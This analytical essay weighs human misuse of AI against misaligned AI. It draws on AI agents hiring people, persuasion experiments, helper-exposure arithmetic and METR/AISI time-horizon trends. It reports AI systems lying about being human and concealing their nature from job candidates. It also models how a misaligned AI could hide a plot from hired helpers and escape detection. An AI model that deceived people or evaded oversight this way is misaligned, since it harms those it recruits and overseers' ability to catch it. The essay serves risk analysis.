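The best-known early case of an AI hiring someone is from 2023, when OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to block programs, and it messaged a worker on the errand service TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher carried out the model's actions on the web, so the test showed that GPT-4 could write a convincing lie, but not that it could organise a job alone.

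In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people signed up within weeks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 advertisements visible on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker. Software had posted 99 of the advertisements through channels meant for programs, although a person could have been operating the software.

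Few of these jobs seem to have led to any work. About 295 of the 12,049 advertised places had been filled, on the reading that best fits the paper's other counts. People had sent in 50,953 applications, so a shortage of willing workers was clearly not what limited the market. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid.

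*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers a larger set of listings from 31 May, almost all from RentAHuman. Of 981 listings, 779 advertised a real task, and nearly half of those required someone to act in the physical world. Only 72 carried a label identifying the requester as an agent or bot, and these came from just 20 display names. The labels are unreliable, since in February the platform had marked the posters of all 99 software-posted advertisements as human. These studies cannot show how many requesters were AI agents acting on their own, and most employers in a market advertised for AI employers may be human.

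Both studies show that workers learn little about a job. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see a description of the task but not its purpose, and cannot reliably tell whether a person or a program has hired them. They found advertisements for fraud and impersonation, which they attributed to malicious people. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 advertisements with one false alarm, but the platform had no such screening. They found only suggestive evidence of agents with aims of their own, such as an account named after a programming assistant that had advertised parts of its own work.

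### AI agents that run shops

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna found contractors and painters, advertised jobs and interviewed candidates. Luna needed staff because it could not stock shelves, open the door or stop shoplifters. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at an Andon café also screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without a person's involvement.

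The agents recruited staff competently but managed erratically. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, and it scheduled staff so badly that the shop closed for three days. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident entry with a partly AI-generated summary, adds that Luna tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan by mistake. Willison (2026) reports that an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a Stockholm café without a stove. The baristas kept a shelf of its strangest purchases.

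In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the dismissal took weeks because Luna had lost track of its own staff handbook, and Andon Labs had to remind it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes customers who visited while Luna was offline and could not pay because nobody had authorised the employee to take payment. Two weeks of emails followed, and the mugs they had bought arrived broken.

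These failures may not last. Andon Labs and Anthropic earlier put an agent called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, where it lost money and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic reports that the shop did better in a second phase with newer models. The company also changed the agent's instructions and gave it more tools, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

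A harmful project would need workers who stay, follow instructions and keep quiet. The AI agent Luna manages workers who are formally employed by Andon Labs, which says it steps in if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. Even so, some workers disliked the arrangement. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* includes a description of working for an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting". daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own post, reports that Luna sometimes did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would make them harder to hire. An AI that hides what it is can hire more people, but some of them may leave or complain when they find out.

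### AI against champion debaters

An AI could hire people who want the money, but it would have to persuade others to help. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with four experiments and 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included random members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research,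 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control chat, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by about 13. In a later experiment, 19 professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI again did better. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI average.

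The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over debaters who had extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing false claims.

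In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's advantage is more certain than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

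When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

### From a donation to a crime

The experiment shows that an AI can get people to do somewhat more of something they already approve of, in this case giving away part of a £1 bonus, which is cheap, legal and widely admired. It offers little evidence about whether an AI can get someone to commit a crime, since helping with serious harm is dangerous and most people think it wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and note that the participants had volunteered to take part in surveys.

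An AI recruiting helpers needs to find a few willing people rather than shift average opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would knowingly help after a long conversation, and that one in 1,000 would report the approach to the police. An AI looking for ten helpers would have to approach about 100,000 people, and about 100 of them would report it. A more persuasive AI could approach fewer people, but those it failed to persuade would still have heard the proposal.

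Attachment might work better than argument, because it grows over weeks and the AI need not reveal any purpose at the start. The volunteers who chatted with a scam-style AI for a week came to trust it more than the human partner. Some people have gone further and publicly defended a chatbot. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. He said so publicly and invited a lawyer to talk to the model on its behalf, and Google dismissed him. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

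In the most serious case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion on the app Replika, which had encouraged him. He seems to have had the idea before he started using the chatbot, and the chatbot had no plan of its own for him to carry out.

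None of these systems was trying to recruit anyone, so the cases do not show how well a deliberate attempt would work. Lemoine's case is perhaps the most relevant to a misaligned AI, because he worked for the company that developed the system. An employee who believes a model deserves protection might help it in ways an outsider could not, and might do so openly and in good conscience.

### The chance that somebody talks

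Each helper who understands the plan might report it. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ helpers all stay silent is

$$0.95^{n}$$

If each helper independently has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, the chance that none do is 36% for 20 helpers and 8% for 50. It falls below one half at 14 helpers. The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the crime, the pay and the fear of punishment. It is also doubtful that helpers would act independently. Members of a close group may all stay loyal, as most of Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle did for years, and a single arrest can lead several people to confess.

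Helpers who do not know the purpose have less to report. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting, there is a 78% chance that none of 50 helpers reports. With 139 helpers, that chance falls below one half.

| Helpers | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|
| 20 who know the purpose | 36% |
| 50 who know the purpose | 8% |
| 5 who know and 45 who do not | 62% |
| 50 who do not know | 78% |

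An AI that hired people for separate errands, or a human attacker who used an AI to divide up the work, could keep nearly all of them in the last group. But some jobs are hard to disguise. A courier can carry a box without knowing what is in it, but someone who grows a dangerous organism for months will probably start to wonder. The open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code saw enough to refuse.

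A report also has to reach someone who believes it and acts on it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests continued. The police might take a worker's story about a strange online employer less seriously than an automatic alarm at an AI company. If only half of all reports led to action, the effective rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and 50 knowing helpers would have a 28% chance of escaping detection.

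### The same helpers for a human attacker

A person who misuses AI can post the same advertisements as a misaligned AI, run the same persuasive model and hide the purpose in the same way. The exposure formula is also the same for both. Hiring and persuasion therefore weaken the limit on numbers as much for a human attacker as for a misaligned AI, so any lasting difference between the two must have another cause.

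Running many copies gives a misaligned AI only a partial advantage over people who misuse AI. It can hold thousands of conversations at once, but the studio behind the fake dating apps rented the same ability. A misaligned AI would have the advantage if customers already talked to it every day, because it would not have to find strangers and win their trust.

Humans are currently better than AIs at pursuing an aim for a long time. Kaczynski carried out bombings for 17 years. Luna lost track of its handbook within weeks, and Cotra lists long-term memory among the abilities where AI agents still lag behind people. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a new model may not share the old one's aim. Better memory would change this, since an AI does not age or become afraid.

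An AI also needs a front to sign a lease, hold a bank account and turn up in person, as Andon Labs did for Luna. A human attacker can do these things without one. The front is another way the AI could be exposed, though it also gives the police someone else to arrest.

Suppose that a plot with 20 knowing helpers is exposed 64% of the time. A human attacker who goes to prison after the first exposure gets one attempt, with a 36% chance of keeping it secret. An AI that could start again with new people after each exposure would have about a 74% chance of keeping at least one of three attempts secret. It gets the second and third attempts only if investigators find the human helpers but don't trace the plot back to the model. If they do trace it back, the developer can shut down every copy of the model that it controls.

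## Trends and expert judgement on how long human limits will last

An agent that can work longer without help is more useful to an attacker, and more dangerous if it is misaligned. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If time horizons keep growing, people will supply less and less of the skill and attention an attack requires.

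### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success $p$ from the time $t$ that the task takes a person:

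$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}$$

$H$ is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when $t = H$. The number $b$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. If $b$ were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks. But someone planning a coup, who gets only one attempt, would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

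A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. An attacker who kept retrying tasks of that length would therefore complete at most about two-thirds of them, so retrying helps less than it would if the attempts were independent.

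### How fast the horizons are growing

METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. On these, the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for that model.

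AISI runs a similar measurement for hacking, using an 80% success rate and a limit on computing. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI also calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included.

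| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 50% success, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Software tasks, 50% success, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| Software tasks, 50% success, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |
| Software tasks, 80% success, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 52 times |
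| Hacking tasks, 80% success, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Hacking tasks, 80% success, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |

The fastest estimate, a doubling time of 89 days, is one of the least certain. The same calculation on METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days, so changing the tasks alone raised the estimated yearly growth from about tenfold to seventeenfold. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. A correction that METR (2026) described in March also cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, which lowers the estimated growth rate.

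The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

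Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth may therefore have been easy to achieve. But the horizon also grew quickly above 30 minutes, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling time of under four months. If the March correction took the full 20% off Opus 4.5 alone, the doubling time would be about 4.3 months.

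Forecasts of a slowdown have not yet come true. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their computing on reinforcement learning. METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that two GPT-6 models took over a simulated network that AISI had spent five months building, and that AISI then said there was no evidence that the acceleration in hacking would slow.

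### An eightfold increase in a year

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows in a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/4} = 8$$

In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, the AI worked alone for about 150 minutes on a typical task and its operator then spent about six minutes on review, so one person could run 26 such tasks at once. Suppose that the stretch of unsupervised work grows in step with the horizon, to 1,200 minutes. With the same six-minute review, one person could run

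$$\frac{1200 + 6}{6} = 201$$

tasks. But if the review also takes eight times as long, because there is eight times as much work to check, the figure becomes $(1200 + 48)/48 = 26$, exactly as before. Longer horizons relax the limit on attention only if checking grows more slowly than the work. An attacker can arrange this by letting a program do the checking, or by accepting more mistakes.

The trend may also overstate what agents can do in a live attack. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured horizons for other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer. These horizons grew at similar rates but from very different levels.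 A software horizon of 16 hours therefore does not show how long an AI could direct a beginner at a laboratory bench.

Live networks have people defending them, and AISI says its measurements do not show how well models' hacking ability will carry over to defended systems. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the December test result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but thinks a person steering the agent could improve the results.

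### How much help agents get at work

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how often people step in when agents do real work. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Almost half of the successes may have come without any, which could be enough for a thief who runs hundreds of agents. OpenAI's staff also have good reason to step in early, since they are at their desks and want the result, so the figure reflects how much help people gave, which may be more than the agents needed.

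In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He writes that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predict, and that the gap is widening. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks, while real work is messy. Another possibility is that staff give better models harder work, which would flatten the trend even while the models improve.

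Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Taken at face value, the figures show a very fast shift in who directs the work, but they don't count the hours people spent supervising.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic develops its models, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. By the ceiling formula, a twelvefold speed-up of part of the work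 and a 1.9-fold speed-up of the whole are consistent if about half the work had not sped up. The comparison is rough because benchmark scores do not measure work done, the staff estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and the newest model had been in use for only part of the year. Human researchers remained in control, but METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

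The work that still needs people seems to be work whose success is hard to check. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Developers improve models largely by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check whether an answer is right.

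Much of a hacking operation passes that test, because a password works or it doesn't. Judging whether a defender has noticed an intrusion, or whether a victim can afford a ransom, is harder to check. If the pattern lasts, people will keep making these decisions the longest. But the decisions take up little of an attacker's time, and Claude was already proposing ransom demands in 2025.

### What 272 experts expected

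The largest recent survey that compares misuse with misalignment is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The study questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

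The experts considered 24 risks and rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

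| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

The weapons and cyberattacks category covers people who use AI as a weapon, so it is the closest match to misuse. The experts rated it about four percentage points above misalignment, but its 95% interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and the two ratings come from partly different people. Of the experts, 84 claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 claimed knowledge of misalignment. The highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, includes harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems. Safeguards cut the estimates for misuse and misalignment by similar proportions, 43% and 47%.

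These ratings can't show whether misuse has a ceiling. An attack that kills two million people and the extinction of humanity fall into the same top category, so an expert who thinks misuse levels off and misalignment does not could still rate both the same. Five years is also a short time for the difference to appear.

Taken as forecasts, the experts' estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths. The experts disagreed more about misalignment than about risks such as cybercrime, because there is no past record of misalignment to base estimates on.

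They also answered before the hacking incidents of 2026. One expert expected that by 2030 models might complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own. If task length doubled every four months from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, it would reach 80 hours in early 2027. Bengio and colleagues reported a more cautious figure of half an hour for programming tasks in February 2026, but even that had at least tripled in a year, doubling every seven and a half months or faster.

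Security agencies have focused on human attackers. In June, the agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and could outpace current cybersecurity practice within months, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### Whether the trends favour either risk

METR and AISI measure whether an agent can reach a goal, regardless of whether an attacker set the goal or the agent adopted it. The growth in time horizons therefore weakens the claim that human skill and attention will keep limiting misuse. It does not support the idea that harm from misalignment will grow while harm from misuse stays constant. Nobody has a comparable trend for physical reach or the number of willing helpers, which limit both human attackers and misaligned AI.

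Attackers do get the newest abilities later. With open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking and time horizons doubling every four months, an attacker who relies on downloaded models would have a horizon 30% to 50% as long as the best model's, growing just as fast. A misaligned AI is more likely to be one of the newest systems, possibly one its developer has not yet released, like the internal models that METR found Anthropic's staff using. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it also gives a misaligned system a lead over human attackers that grows in hours while the ratio between their horizons stays the same.

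Falling human involvement also affects the two risks differently. For an attacker, reviewing an agent's work only takes time, but for an AI company it is also a way to catch a misaligned system. If the company's staff check less because agents need less help, they save time, as an attacker would, but lose some of that protection. The risk from misalignment would then rise even if the systems were no more likely to be misaligned. Companies could avoid this by continuing to check work that agents can do without help.
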